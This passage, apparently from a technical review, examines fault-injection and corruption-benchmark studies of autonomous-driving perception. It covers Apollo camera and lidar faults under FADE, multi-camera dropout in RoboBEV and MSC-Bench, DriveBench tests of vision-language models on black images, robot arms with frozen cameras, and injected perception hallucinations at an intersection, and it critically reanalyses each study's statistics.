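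Unlike DriveFI, the earlier search tool by Jha and colleagues, FADE uses the results of previous drives to select faults. This takes more simulation than DriveFI's method but requires no model of the driving system.

### What the camera faults did to Apollo

Tian and colleagues generated 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the procedure ten times with new scenario settings. The table gives the average number of violations per 100 scenarios.

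| Camera fault | Kind | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | Active | 34.2 |
| Internal scatter | Active | 33.3 |
| Overexposure | Passive | 28.1 |
| Lens occlusion | Passive | 25.8 |
| Blur | Active | 25.0 |
| External scatter | Passive | 24.9 |
| Snow grains | Passive | 22.6 |
| Raindrops | Passive | 10.2 |
| White balance shift | Passive | 9.4 |
| Ice | Passive | 2.7 |
| Dust | Passive | 1.8 |
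| Deflection | Active | 0.6 |
| Displacement | Active | 0.6 |
| Change in lens brightness | Active | 0.5 |
| Internal dirt | Active | 0.4 |
| Mist | Passive | 0.2 |

These figures are probably numbers of scenarios, since none exceeds 100. According to the paper, a fault counts as able to cause violations in a scenario if more than five of the versions tried there caused one. On this reading, 34.2 means that in about a third of the scenarios, the search found at least six versions of the broken-lens fault that made Apollo commit a violation.

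The search looks for the worst settings, and most real cracks may be nothing like them, so the result does not mean that a car with a broken lens gets into trouble on a third of its drives. Estimating the real frequency would require a random sample of cracks that occur on the road and some idea of how often lenses crack. The counts also depend on the range the search allows for each setting. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that these ranges could affect how hard violations are to find, and plan to study this.

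The count for overexposure varied between 22 and 34 across the ten repetitions, although Tian and colleagues call the effects of the faults "predictable and deterministic". Drawing 100 new scenarios each time would produce about that much variation by chance. Across all 1,000 scenarios, the higher averages are uncertain by about 3 either way, so broken lens and internal scatter are statistically tied, but both clearly did more harm than blur.

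Seven faults scored below 3. Tian and colleagues conclude that fusion makes Apollo robust to slight visual disturbances, because the lidar data make up for what the camera misses. This is plausible for deflection and displacement, since the lidar still measures where an obstacle is and the fusion component can match a slightly misplaced camera box to that obstacle.

The brightness results are harder to explain. Changes in lens brightness were nearly harmless, while overexposure caused violations in more than a quarter of the scenarios. An overexposed image can lose its lane markings, which Apollo 3.5 did not get from lidar, but a very dark image loses them too. The difference may just reflect how strongly each fault model altered the image.

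The paper contradicts itself about ice, first listing it among the faults that Apollo tolerates and later grouping it with heavy snow as something that severely blocks the light. The counts in these tests support the first statement, with 2.7 for ice and 22.6 for snow. Tian and colleagues explain the differences between snow, rain, dust and mist by how much light each lets through and scatters. That may be right, but the experiment did not vary these properties one at a time. A thicker layer of simulated ice might also have produced a very different count.

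### Misread traffic lights

A camera's white balance setting compensates for the colour of the light, so that a white wall looks white at noon and at sunset. If the setting drifts, the whole image takes on a tint. Tian and colleagues found that this fault caused violations in only two situations, both at traffic lights.

When the image had a light red tint, Apollo mistook a green light for red, stopped at the intersection and held up traffic. When the tint was light yellow, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove on, although it had not yet crossed the stop line. This second error could cause a collision with crossing traffic.

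The lidar could not correct either error, because it doesn't measure the colour of the lamp. A second sensor can compensate only for lost information that it also measures. The average of 9.4 is misleading because it includes highways and other roads without traffic lights, where the fault could not cause a violation. If a third of the scenarios had traffic lights, the fault would have caused violations in about 28% of those.

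Some of the harm from other camera faults may have the same cause, since a crack or a plastic bag can hide a traffic light from the only sensor able to read it. But Tian and colleagues attribute the violations under these faults mainly to missed or misclassified objects when something near the car changed its motion. Counts for each of the four types of violation would help settle this, but the tables give only totals.

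### Lidar faults and faults with a common cause

Lidar faults did much more damage:

| Lidar fault | Example of a cause | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Bumpy road turns the sensor | 95.0 |
| Displacement | Bumpy road moves the sensor | 90.6 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Airport or power plant nearby | 87.4 |
| Rain and snow pollution | Water, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
| Crosstalk | Signals from another vehicle's lidar | 78.6 |
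| Strong light interference | Bright light occupies the detectors | 65.7 |
| Beam loss | Ageing laser | 60.8 |
| Line fault | Noise from internal circuits | 51.0 |

Even the mildest lidar fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault. The eight lidar faults caused an average of 77 violations, compared with 14 for the 16 camera faults.

The contrast is greatest for deflection, in which a sensor has turned on its mount. Deflection scored 0.6 for the camera and 95 for the lidar. Apollo takes the positions of obstacles mainly from the lidar, so any error in the lidar's direction becomes an error in those positions. If the lidar turns sideways by 1°, a car 30 metres ahead appears about half a metre to one side of its true position. At 60 metres, the error is about a metre, enough to make a car near the edge of the neighbouring lane appear to be in the wrong lane.

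Tian and colleagues also report that Apollo tolerates an ageing lidar better than outside interference, and suggest that Apollo may adjust gradually as the sensor gets worse. Their experiment can't show this adjustment, because none of the faults developed over months or years. The counts for beam loss and strong light interference are also close, at 60.8 and 65.7.

These results hold for Apollo's way of combining the sensors. A system that relied more on the camera could well show the opposite pattern. Toschi and colleagues suggest that the fusion component should change its main sensor according to the situation. Fusion can also happen inside the neural networks, which exchange intermediate results instead of finished boxes. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* that such tightly coupled systems coped less well with the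 loss of a signal.

Sensor fusion helps most when the sensors fail at different times. Tian and colleagues consider it rare for independent faults to occur at the same time, so they combined only faults that one cause can produce in both sensors. A bumpy road can shift the camera and the lidar, sleet can cover both, and an oncoming car's high beams can dazzle both.

For the bumpy road, the lidar fault caused almost all of the damage. The average was 95.9 with both camera and lidar out of position, and 95 with lidar deflection alone. Rain on both sensors scored 38.7, much less than the 85.8 for rain and snow pollution on the lidar alone. Adding a camera fault is unlikely to have improved the result, so the simulated rain was probably milder than the mixture of water, snow and mud in the lidar pollution fault.

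Tian and colleagues emphasise strong light, which overexposes the camera image and also reduces the lidar's range and the number of points it measures. Neither sensor can then fill the gaps left by the other, and according to the paper, the number of violations rises significantly.

The paper charts the joint result without printing the number, but the separate counts provide a standard for judging it. Overexposure alone caused violations in 28.1% of scenarios and lidar interference alone in 65.7%. If the two faults acted independently, and each caused trouble in its own share of scenarios, at least one of them would do so in

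$$1 - (1-0.281)(1-0.657) = 75.3\%$$

of the scenarios. A joint count of about 75 would therefore be no evidence that the loss of both sensors is worse than the sum of its parts. To demonstrate that, one would have to find scenarios in which Apollo copes with each fault separately but fails when both occur together.

### Random search and an earlier benchmark

To test whether the genetic algorithm helped, Tian and colleagues compared FADE with a random search that tried the same number of settings in the same scenarios. The random search found fewer violations for both sensors and missed some of the harmful types of camera fault. It still found every harmful type of lidar fault, presumably because such a large share of the possible lidar settings caused violations.

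The comparison favours the genetic algorithm if a scenario counts only after more than five violations. Once the algorithm finds one harmful setting, it tries similar ones, many of which will probably be harmful too. A random search chooses each setting without using earlier results. Suppose that 5% of the possible settings are harmful in some scenario and that each method tries 40. The random search has an 87% chance of finding at least one harmful setting, but only a 1.4% chance of finding more than five. A developer who wants to know whether a dangerous version of the fault exists needs only one, so it would be useful to compare the methods by whether they find at least one.

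Tian and colleagues also compared their fault models with the corruptions that Gao and colleagues had used to test seven fusion systems for detection, tracking and depth estimation. That earlier benchmark, like the later *MSC-Bench* (2025), involves no driving. Tian and colleagues therefore connected the matching corruptions to Apollo and used the same scenarios and genetic search as for their own fault models.

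| Corruption in the benchmark | Violations | Fault in FADE | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter image | 9.6 | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Darker image | 0.4 | Change in lens brightness | 0.5 |
| Image noise | 18.6 | Internal scatter | 33.3 |
| Motion and focus blur | 18.5 | Blur | 25.0 |
| Gaussian noise in the point cloud | 41.1 | Line fault | 51.0 |
| Impulse noise in the point cloud | 60.5 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
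| Lidar signal loss | 50.6 | Beam loss | 60.8 |
| Fog | 0.3 | Mist | 0.2 |
| Rain | 25.8 | Rain on lens and lidar | 38.7 |
| Misaligned sensors | 52.5 | Deflection and displacement | 95.9 |

FADE's faults caused more violations in eight of the ten rows and about as many in the other two. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that its fault injection is more effective, but a fault model can produce more violations simply by damaging the data more. An entirely white image would probably cause more violations than any camera fault in the table, even though it would be a poor model of a sunny day.

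The two models in several pairs also represent different things. The benchmark models rain falling in front of the car, while FADE models rain on the sensors. Which results are more trustworthy depends on how closely each model matches real damage. Gao and colleagues did check their rain and fog models with a classifier trained on real weather, whereas the comparison in Apollo measures only the harm done. In that comparison, the camera faults rank similarly under both sets of models, with noise and blur dangerous and darkness and fog nearly harmless.

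### Did the faults cause the violations?

Tian and colleagues criticise Ceccarelli and Secci's earlier camera-only campaign for not verifying that the faults caused the violations it found, since some could have happened without them. The criticism is only partly fair, because Ceccarelli and Secci also did golden (fault-free) runs with the same traffic. The 4 collisions in those runs can explain very few of the 141 collisions that occurred with a black image.

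The criticism does apply to mild faults such as a single dead pixel or banding, whose collision totals barely exceeded those of the golden runs. FADE removes this uncertainty by comparing each drive with the same drive without the fault, and by discarding scenarios in which Apollo fails even without a fault.

FADE checks each scenario with a single fault-free drive, then runs many drives with the fault. Since closed-loop runs of the same scene vary slightly, a scenario that Apollo barely handles could pass the check by luck. If Apollo fails such a scenario 20% of the time without any fault, it has an 80% chance of passing the check. In 40 further drives, it then has an 84% chance of failing more than five times, even if the injected fault has no effect.

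The counts for the mildest faults suggest that this rarely happened. Mist and internal dirt went through the same procedure and scored only 0.2 and 0.4. Lucky passes would have raised these counts too, so they can explain very little of the 34.2 for a broken lens. The mild faults thus serve as an unplanned control and make the attribution in the simulator fairly convincing.

Testers can know that a fault caused a violation without knowing which part of Apollo went wrong. The camera network may have missed a pedestrian, the fusion component may have relied on the wrong sensor, or the planner may have responded badly to a small error in position. Tian and colleagues offer explanations of this kind, but their comparison records only the movements of the car and the other road users. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*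 addresses this problem for perception, where faults in several modules can contribute to the same failure.

### Replaying the failures on a real car

For the road tests, Tian and colleagues used a small autonomous vehicle with one camera, a 32-beam lidar and Apollo 6.0 EDU, an educational version of the software. They chose faults that had caused many violations in the simulator and that they could imitate without breaking the sensors. They covered part of the lens with paper to imitate lens occlusion, and put coloured confetti on the lens in place of mud to imitate external scatter. They turned or moved the lidar by hand, and dazzled both sensors with a powerful flashlight. They used cardboard boxes to represent the other road users.

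For each fault, the researchers picked one violation at random from each of the ten simulation campaigns and tried to reproduce all ten with the real car. They did this five times.

| Fault on the real car | Lowest of five rounds | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens occlusion | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| External scatter | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Lidar deflection | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Lidar displacement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
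| Strong light on both sensors | 80% | 92% | 100% |

The averages correspond to 30 of 50 cases for lens occlusion and 46 of 50 for strong light. If all 50 cases were different, the 95% intervals are 46% to 72% for lens occlusion and 81% to 97% for strong light. Strong light therefore reproduced more reliably than the camera faults. The small differences between the two camera faults, and between the two lidar faults, are not meaningful.

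This evidence is valuable because few fault injection studies include a real vehicle. It shows that many of the failures also occur outside the simulator. But Tian and colleagues overstate the result when they call the effects deterministic in the real world and say they mirror the simulation. About four in ten of the camera cases did not recur in the real vehicle, even though they copied the position and extent of the simulated damage as closely as they could.

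Every case tested on the real car had already failed in the simulator, under settings that a search had selected, so the percentages are not failure rates for cars with a covered or dirty lens. The tests also included no cases that Apollo had handled safely in simulation. If the real car had failed in 60% of those too, the simulator would have been no use for predicting which situations are dangerous.

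The paper reports no fault-free drives with the real car either. In the simulator, such drives were the basis for concluding that the fault was responsible, but their results don't carry over to the real car, which is a different vehicle and faces cardboard boxes instead of people and cars. Apollo might misjudge a box, or stop for it, even with a clean lens. Repeating each of the 50 cases without the paper or confetti would have shown how often that happens.

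## Missing cameras and lost frames in multi-camera and vision-language models

The small vehicle in the Apollo road tests had only one camera. Many driving systems use several that together cover the full circle around the car, so losing one still leaves the network with part of the view. Researchers have studied the loss of a camera mostly on recorded images, using standard sets of damaged data called corruption suites. These tests are open-loop, so their scores measure how much worse a network detects objects or answers questions, but not what a vehicle would do as a result.

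### Corruption suites and relative scores

A corruption suite consists of a fixed list of faults, several severities of each, and a rule for comparing scores on damaged and clean data. Hendrycks and Dietterich established this format in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a suite for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied it to detectors for driving, with 15 corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five severities each. Developers are asked to keep these corruptions out of the training data. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues extended the idea to 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data, also at five severities each, and applied them to the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Researchers still use this suite, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection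 via visual foundation models* (2026).

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite for networks that use several cameras. It applies eight corruptions at three severities to nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with six cameras and a lidar. The damaged data is called "nuScenes-C", but another group uses the same name for data with different faults, so two scores on "nuScenes-C" may not be comparable.

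RoboBEV uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

Half of it is the mean average precision (mAP). The other half comes from five errors $e_k$, in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects that the network did find. (An attribute is, for example, whether a car is parked or moving.)

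From this score, Xie and colleagues calculate two relative measures for each corruption $i$, over the severities $l$:

$$\text{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}} \qquad \text{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{base}}_{i,l})}$$

The resilience rate (RR) is the share of its clean score that a network keeps. The corruption error (CE) compares its shortfall from a perfect score with that of a baseline network, DETR3D, under the same fault. For example, a network called BEVFormer scores 0.5174 on clean images and, on average, 0.3154 with some of its cameras missing. DETR3D scores 0.2859 with the same fault. This gives

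$$\text{RR} = \frac{0.3154}{0.5174} = 60.96\% \qquad \text{CE} = \frac{1-0.3154}{1-0.2859} = 95.87\%$$

DETR3D has a higher resilience rate, 67.68%, but BEVFormer still scores higher when cameras fail because its clean score is higher. A low clean score also explains the best average resilience rate in RoboBEV, 76.87%, which belongs to a small version of BEVFormer that does not use past frames and scores only 0.26 on clean images. The version with past frames keeps only 59.07% of its clean score, but that score is 0.48, so it is still the better detector on damaged images.

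### Camera crash and frame loss

In RoboBEV, a camera crash removes the images of two, four or five of the six cameras, and the same cameras stay missing from frame to frame. Frame loss instead drops each camera's image with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6 at every frame. Averaged over the three severities, each fault removes 61% of the images.

The networks in the suite, known as bird's-eye-view networks, convert the six images into a common representation of the surroundings, usually a map seen from above. If a camera is missing, part of this map has no current input, and the other cameras can't replace it because neighbouring views overlap only at their edges. Some networks also use earlier images, so they may still have a record of a van that was visible a moment ago.

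The clean scores and resilience rates in the table come from the extended study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024).

| Network | Past frames? | Clean NDS | Kept, camera crash | Kept, frame loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | No | 0.422 | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| BEVFormer (base) | Yes | 0.517 | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Sparse4D | Yes | 0.544 | 52.8% | 48.0% |
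| BEVerse (small) | Yes | 0.495 | 68.0% | 50.2% |
| SOLOFusion, short history | Yes | 0.391 | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| SOLOFusion, long history | Yes | 0.485 | 65.1% | 51.3% |
| SOLOFusion, both | Yes | 0.538 | 70.7% | 64.4% |

A rate of 68% can mean that DETR3D finds far fewer than two thirds of the objects, because NDS includes five errors that are measured only on the objects it finds. Suppose DETR3D finds nothing in the missing views and performs as before in the others. If the objects are spread evenly over the cameras, its mAP falls from 0.347 to about 0.135, but the five errors don't change. Its NDS would then be about 0.316, or 75% of the clean score. The actual rate of 68% is lower, so DETR3D did somewhat worse than if it had only lost the objects in the missing views.

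Frame loss lowered every network's score more than a camera crash did, although both faults remove the same share of images. This is possibly because a crash always leaves at least one camera working. At the highest severity, random frame loss removes all six images in $(5/6)^6$, or 33%, of moments, and a network may then report objects that aren't there. Which cameras keep working could also matter, since some directions contain more traffic than others. A connection that loses at least a third of its images is far worse than one that occasionally drops a frame. How running systems cope with late frames needs separate tests on hardware.

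### Does a memory of past frames help?

Xie and colleagues conclude that a long and rich history makes networks more robust. Their best network under both faults combines a short and a long history, but part of its advantage may come from a training method that the short and long versions lacked, in which rare kinds of object appear more often. Under frame loss, the long version scored slightly higher than the short one (0.249 against 0.220) but kept a smaller share of its fault-free score. Sparse4D also uses past frames and has the lowest rates in the table.

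Both outcomes have a plausible mechanism. A past frame can fill a gap, but if the past frames are damaged too, their errors enter the new map and accumulate. Xie and colleagues measured this in BEVFormer by comparing its internal values on damaged and clean images. The error grew over consecutive damaged frames, yet stayed below that of the same network without a history. The comparison favours the version with a history because the clean reference also used one, so the version without a history would have differed from the reference even on undamaged images.

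Training on damaged images helped much less with missing cameras than with other faults. BEVFormer's score rose from 0.270 to 0.403 under motion blur, but only from 0.315 to 0.327 in a camera crash. DETR3D's score even fell from 0.260 to 0.246 under frame loss. This makes sense because a missing image has none of the information about a car that a blurred image still contains. Pretraining with parts of the camera input hidden worked better, raising the camera-crash score of another network, PETR, from 0.235 to 0.276.

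### Losing all the cameras or most of the lidar

The extended study also includes networks that combine camera and lidar data. Xie and colleagues set every camera pixel to zero to simulate a complete camera failure. When they removed all the lidar data instead, every network's NDS fell to zero, so they kept only the lidar points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car.

| Network | Both sensors: mAP | NDS | No cameras: mAP | NDS | Lidar ahead only: mAP | NDS |
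|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5% | 0.714 | 62.5% | 0.680 | 7.9% | 0.334 |
| TransFusion | 64.5% | 0.689 | 57.6% | 0.646 | 3.4% | 0.347 |
| AutoAlignV2 | 56.5% | 0.614 | 47.9% | 0.565 | Not reported | Not reported |

BEVFusion's mAP fell by 6 points when it lost every camera and by 61 points when it lost most of the lidar data but kept all six camera images intact. A version that Xie and colleagues trained and tested with cameras alone reached 35.6%. The images therefore contained much more usable information than the combined network extracted from them once most of the lidar data were gone. Apollo depended similarly on its lidar in the FADE tests.

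A relative score can be badly misleading. With only the forward lidar data, TransFusion detected almost no objects, and its mAP fell by 95%. A resilience rate based on NDS would still be 50%, because the few objects it detected had fairly accurate boxes, which kept its NDS at half the clean value.

Black camera images can also make a model perform slightly worse than one trained on lidar alone. BEVFusion scored 0.680 without its cameras, while a lidar-only version scored 0.693. In a camera crash, the combined version scored 0.696, so the cameras still working added little over lidar alone. A car that can recognise a camera failure might do better by switching to a separate lidar-only network, although a difference of about 0.01 on recorded scenes is weak evidence that it would drive more safely.

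*MSC-Bench* tests what happens when cameras and lidar fail together. It applies 16 corruptions at three severities to six detectors that combine camera and lidar data, and to four networks that build detailed road maps. Six of the corruptions pair a camera crash or frame loss with a lidar fault. A camera crash, frame loss, and a lidar fault that deletes some of the reflections each had little effect on the detectors on its own. Performance dropped substantially when that lidar fault was combined with either camera fault.

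This is stronger evidence of a joint effect than the Apollo tests provided, because each sensor evidently compensated for damage to the other until both failed. However, *MSC-Bench* measures this only on recordings.

The detectors kept between 54.9% (BEVFusion) and 67.2% (CMT) of their NDS on average over all 16 corruptions. Is-Fusion had the highest clean score but kept only 62.1%, so a developer choosing by that score would have missed the more robust CMT.

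Map building suffers more from camera faults because road markings are flat paint, which cameras detect much better than lidar does. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) reports that networks combining both sensors lost performance to varying degrees when only the cameras failed. In *MSC-Bench*, simulated snow was the worst corruption for map building, reducing mAP from 62.5–74.3% to 19–24%.

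The map results again show the weakness of relative scores. MapTR kept the largest share of its clean mAP, 55.9%, and HIMap the smallest, 50.3%. But HIMap's clean mAP was 74.3%, and MapTR's was 62.5%. Multiplying these figures gives an average mAP on damaged data of 37.4% for HIMap and 34.9% for MapTR, so HIMap built better maps despite its lower relative score.

### Answering driving questions without an image

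A vision-language model takes images and text and responds in text. Developers have tried such models in driving partly because the models can explain a decision in words. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models' answers depend on the images. Their suite, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from nuScenes. The questions cover what surrounding objects are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do, and how it will steer and change speed.

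DriveBench tested 12 models on clean images, images with 15 types of corruption, and completely black images. Its camera crash and frame loss tests both replace images with black frames. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the test design is still useful.

The language model GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. The corruptions barely changed the grades of GPT-4o, then one of the best models. Its average for questions about what the car should do was 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. The corruptions clearly removed information that people needed, because people who answered some of the multiple-choice questions did much worse on corrupted images, and their perception score fell from 47.7 to 38.3.

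Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is a clearer measure, because a well-written explanation earns no points. Each perception question has three answer choices for what an object is doing.

| Respondent | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
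| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without an image. They must have relied on clues in the text. A question names the camera and the object's position in the image, and an object near the middle of the front view is often a car driving ahead. Some answers are also more common than others. Xie and colleagues selected the moments to balance the answers better, but they note in a supplement that the answers still favoured common choices such as "Going ahead".

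LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" under every corruption, and its 13-billion-parameter version was right in 50% of cases with or without an image. If that version always gave the same answer, then that answer is correct for about half of the 200 questions, and scores should be compared with 50%, not the 33% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o's 59% on clean images is then only 18 more correct answers than a model could get by always answering "Going ahead". Its score hardly fell on black images partly because it had shown little perception on clean ones.

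The other three models depended on the image, or at least reacted to its absence. Two of them scored well below 33%, which random guessing would almost never produce over 200 questions. They may have declined to choose an answer. Xie and colleagues saw some models do this when the question mentioned the fault, replying that they could not tell what the object was doing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points under a camera crash and by 11 under frame loss when the question mentioned the fault. In a car, a report that the camera isn't working would be far more useful than a lucky guess, but it counts as a mistake in the accuracy score.

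A high score on such questions is therefore not evidence of good perception, nor is a stable score under camera faults evidence of robustness. Testers need to run each model on black images as a control and count refusals separately. The test also can't show whether a car would brake when the model misses a pedestrian or reports one that isn't there, because the model's answers don't control a vehicle.

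### Robot arms with black and frozen cameras

Vision-language-action models turn images and an instruction directly into movements. Many of the published tests involve robot arms, and unlike the suites above, they are closed-loop. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T, on a simulated arm with one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. They either blacked out one camera's image or froze it at the last frame before the fault. The models also received the arm's current position (proprioception).

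Over 450 runs per condition, π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time and GR00T 51.6% when the scene camera was black. With a black wrist camera, they succeeded 13.1% and 12.2% of the time. Freezing the image lowered success further, to between 5.8% and 9.3% for the scene camera and at most 3.6% for the wrist camera.

The next table shows π0.5's results on one group of tasks, with 150 runs per row. All columns except the third refer to faults that lasted from the start of the run.

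| Fault | Success | Success if the fault began after the gripper closed | Moved another object | Sustained strong force | Joint too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 66.0% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 77.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 69.3% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

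A frozen image is dangerous because it looks normal. For the first 20 control steps, or one second, the commands with a frozen wrist camera pointed in almost the same direction as those with a working camera. Between about 2.5 and 4 seconds, the two sets of commands were unrelated. The arm had moved, but the image still showed it at the start, so the model kept commanding a movement that the arm had already made. A black image is unlike anything in normal operation, and the models responded to it with smaller movements.

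Suh and colleagues repeated some of the tests with π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in all 10 trials without a fault, in 9 of 10 when the scene camera's image was black, in 5 of 10 when it was frozen, and in none with either fault in the wrist camera. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene image, the robot also touched something it should not have. Ten trials per condition are too few to establish that freezing the scene camera was worse than blacking it out (the 95% intervals for the success rate are 24% to 76% and 60% to 98%), but the importance of the wrist camera is much clearer.

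Training helped more than it had in RoboBEV. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image with black in 20% of the training samples. The success rate rose from about 22% to 94.7% with a black scene camera, and even with a frozen one it rose from 2.7% to 53.0%. The arm's cameras often show the same objects, so the model can learn to rely on the remaining view, whereas the cameras around a car mostly face different directions.

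They also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. It replaces the internal values computed from the faulty image with their average over normal images. With a black scene camera, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which the arm moved another object doubled from 6.7% to 13.3%. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) instead repairs the image before it reaches the model and reports nearly normal success under severe corruption. That can work for dead pixels or dirt, which leave part of the scene visible, but not for a black frame, which has no image content to restore.

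*LIBERO-RIG* (October 2026) tests cameras that have moved or turned. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.0% of runs with errors in the camera's position and 70.1% with errors in its orientation. Further training on varied images raised these rates to 78.7% and 86.7%. The training made almost no difference for faults that leave the image unchanged, such as a rotation of the coordinate system in which the robot carries out its commands. This suggests that training a car's network on damaged images may not prepare it for a calibration error elsewhere in the system, although only a driving test could confirm this.

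## Injecting perception errors instead of image faults

In a car with separate perception and planning software, a damaged image can do harm only by causing mistakes in the perception module's output, so an experimenter can insert those mistakes directly without altering the image. The injector deletes a car from the list of detected objects, adds one that doesn't exist, or moves one two metres to the left, and the planner chooses a path and speed based on the false list. The Virginia group did this to openpilot in 2018 by overwriting the detected lane positions. The method doesn't suit a network like Learning by Cheating, which turns a picture into waypoints and has no object list to alter.

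Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the idea as

$$R = DP(W + E)$$

where $W$ is the true set of surrounding objects, $E$ the perception error, $DP$ the driving policy and $R$ the car's response. An image test obtains $E$ by running a detector on a damaged picture. A perception error model generates $E$ from the true positions, which a simulator already knows. This saves a lot of computing, because the simulator no longer has to draw every frame at the resolution and rate of a real camera.

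### Six hallucinations at one intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. They borrow the word "hallucination" from psychology and define it as a perception failure that produces an experience as forceful and clear as a real one, but without a matching stimulus. This definition fits detecting a car that isn't there better than missing one that is, but in practice they use the word for any distortion of the information that perception passes to the control software, whatever the cause.

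The simulated car has to cross a one-way street at an intersection without traffic lights. Five other cars approach from its left with the right of way, at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicts when each one will reach the intersection, looks for a gap between them, and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ends when the car crosses safely, collides, or stops for good because it finds no gap.

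All six types of hallucination enter at the same point, between perception and control:

- **Missed detection** removes one of the first three crossing cars from the data.
- **Phantom perception** adds a car that doesn't exist.
- **Blind region** removes every car within a sector 40°, 50° or 60° wide on the left.
- **Angular drift** rotates the positions of the detected cars by 5° to 25°, as a camera turned on its mount might.
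- **Linear drift** multiplies each car's distance to the intersection by the same random factor between 0 and 2.
- **Latency** delays the data by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.

These types have 20 configurations in total. Nascimento and colleagues combined each with five probabilities, from 1% to 50%, and two kinds of persistence, which gave 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. For an intermittent hallucination, the program makes a new random draw in every control cycle, or about every 14.5 milliseconds. For a permanent one, it draws once at the start and keeps the hallucination on or off for the whole run. The team ended up with 9,661 valid runs with the injection module on and 8,695 with it off, all from a single laptop.

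### Collision rates by type

The paper reports odds ratios instead of collision rates. The odds of a collision are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds with and without injection. The published standard error implies 112 collisions in the 8,695 baseline runs, or 1.3%, so one can convert the ratios into approximate collision rates.

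| Hallucination | Odds ratio | Implied collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 6.4% |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom perception | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Latency | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 1.9% |

Five of the six increases are statistically significant, the exception being linear drift. Losing a car from the data did more harm than misplacing it.

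These rates greatly understate the danger of a hallucination when one occurs. The five probabilities for permanent hallucinations average 18.2%, so about 82% of those runs contained no hallucination. The overall collision rate in the permanent conditions was about 4.8%. If the runs without a hallucination had collisions at the baseline rate, roughly one in five of the runs with a hallucination must have ended in a collision. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the faults became active.

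The effects also varied widely around these averages, depending on the configuration. A rotation of 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while no rotation to the left changed them significantly. Hiding or inventing the first car raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter. Errors about the third car presumably made the controller choose a different gap that happened to be safer. The ranking could change with other starting positions, and Nascimento and colleagues caution that the effect sizes apply to this scenario and this simplified controller.

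Their second measure, the smallest distance to another car, has a more basic problem. It averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs and 6.89 metres in the permanent conditions. But if 82% of the permanent runs were free of hallucinations and averaged 8.62 metres, the overall average would be at least

$$0.818 \times 8.62 = 7.05 \text{ metres}$$

even if the distance had been zero in every other run. Something besides the hallucinations must have differed between the two groups. The reduction was also nearly as large at a probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). The collision results look sounder, since the odds ratio was 0.64 at 1%, 1.00 at 5% and 8.53 at 50%, as one would expect if the hallucinations caused the additional collisions.

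### DriveFI and the safety margin

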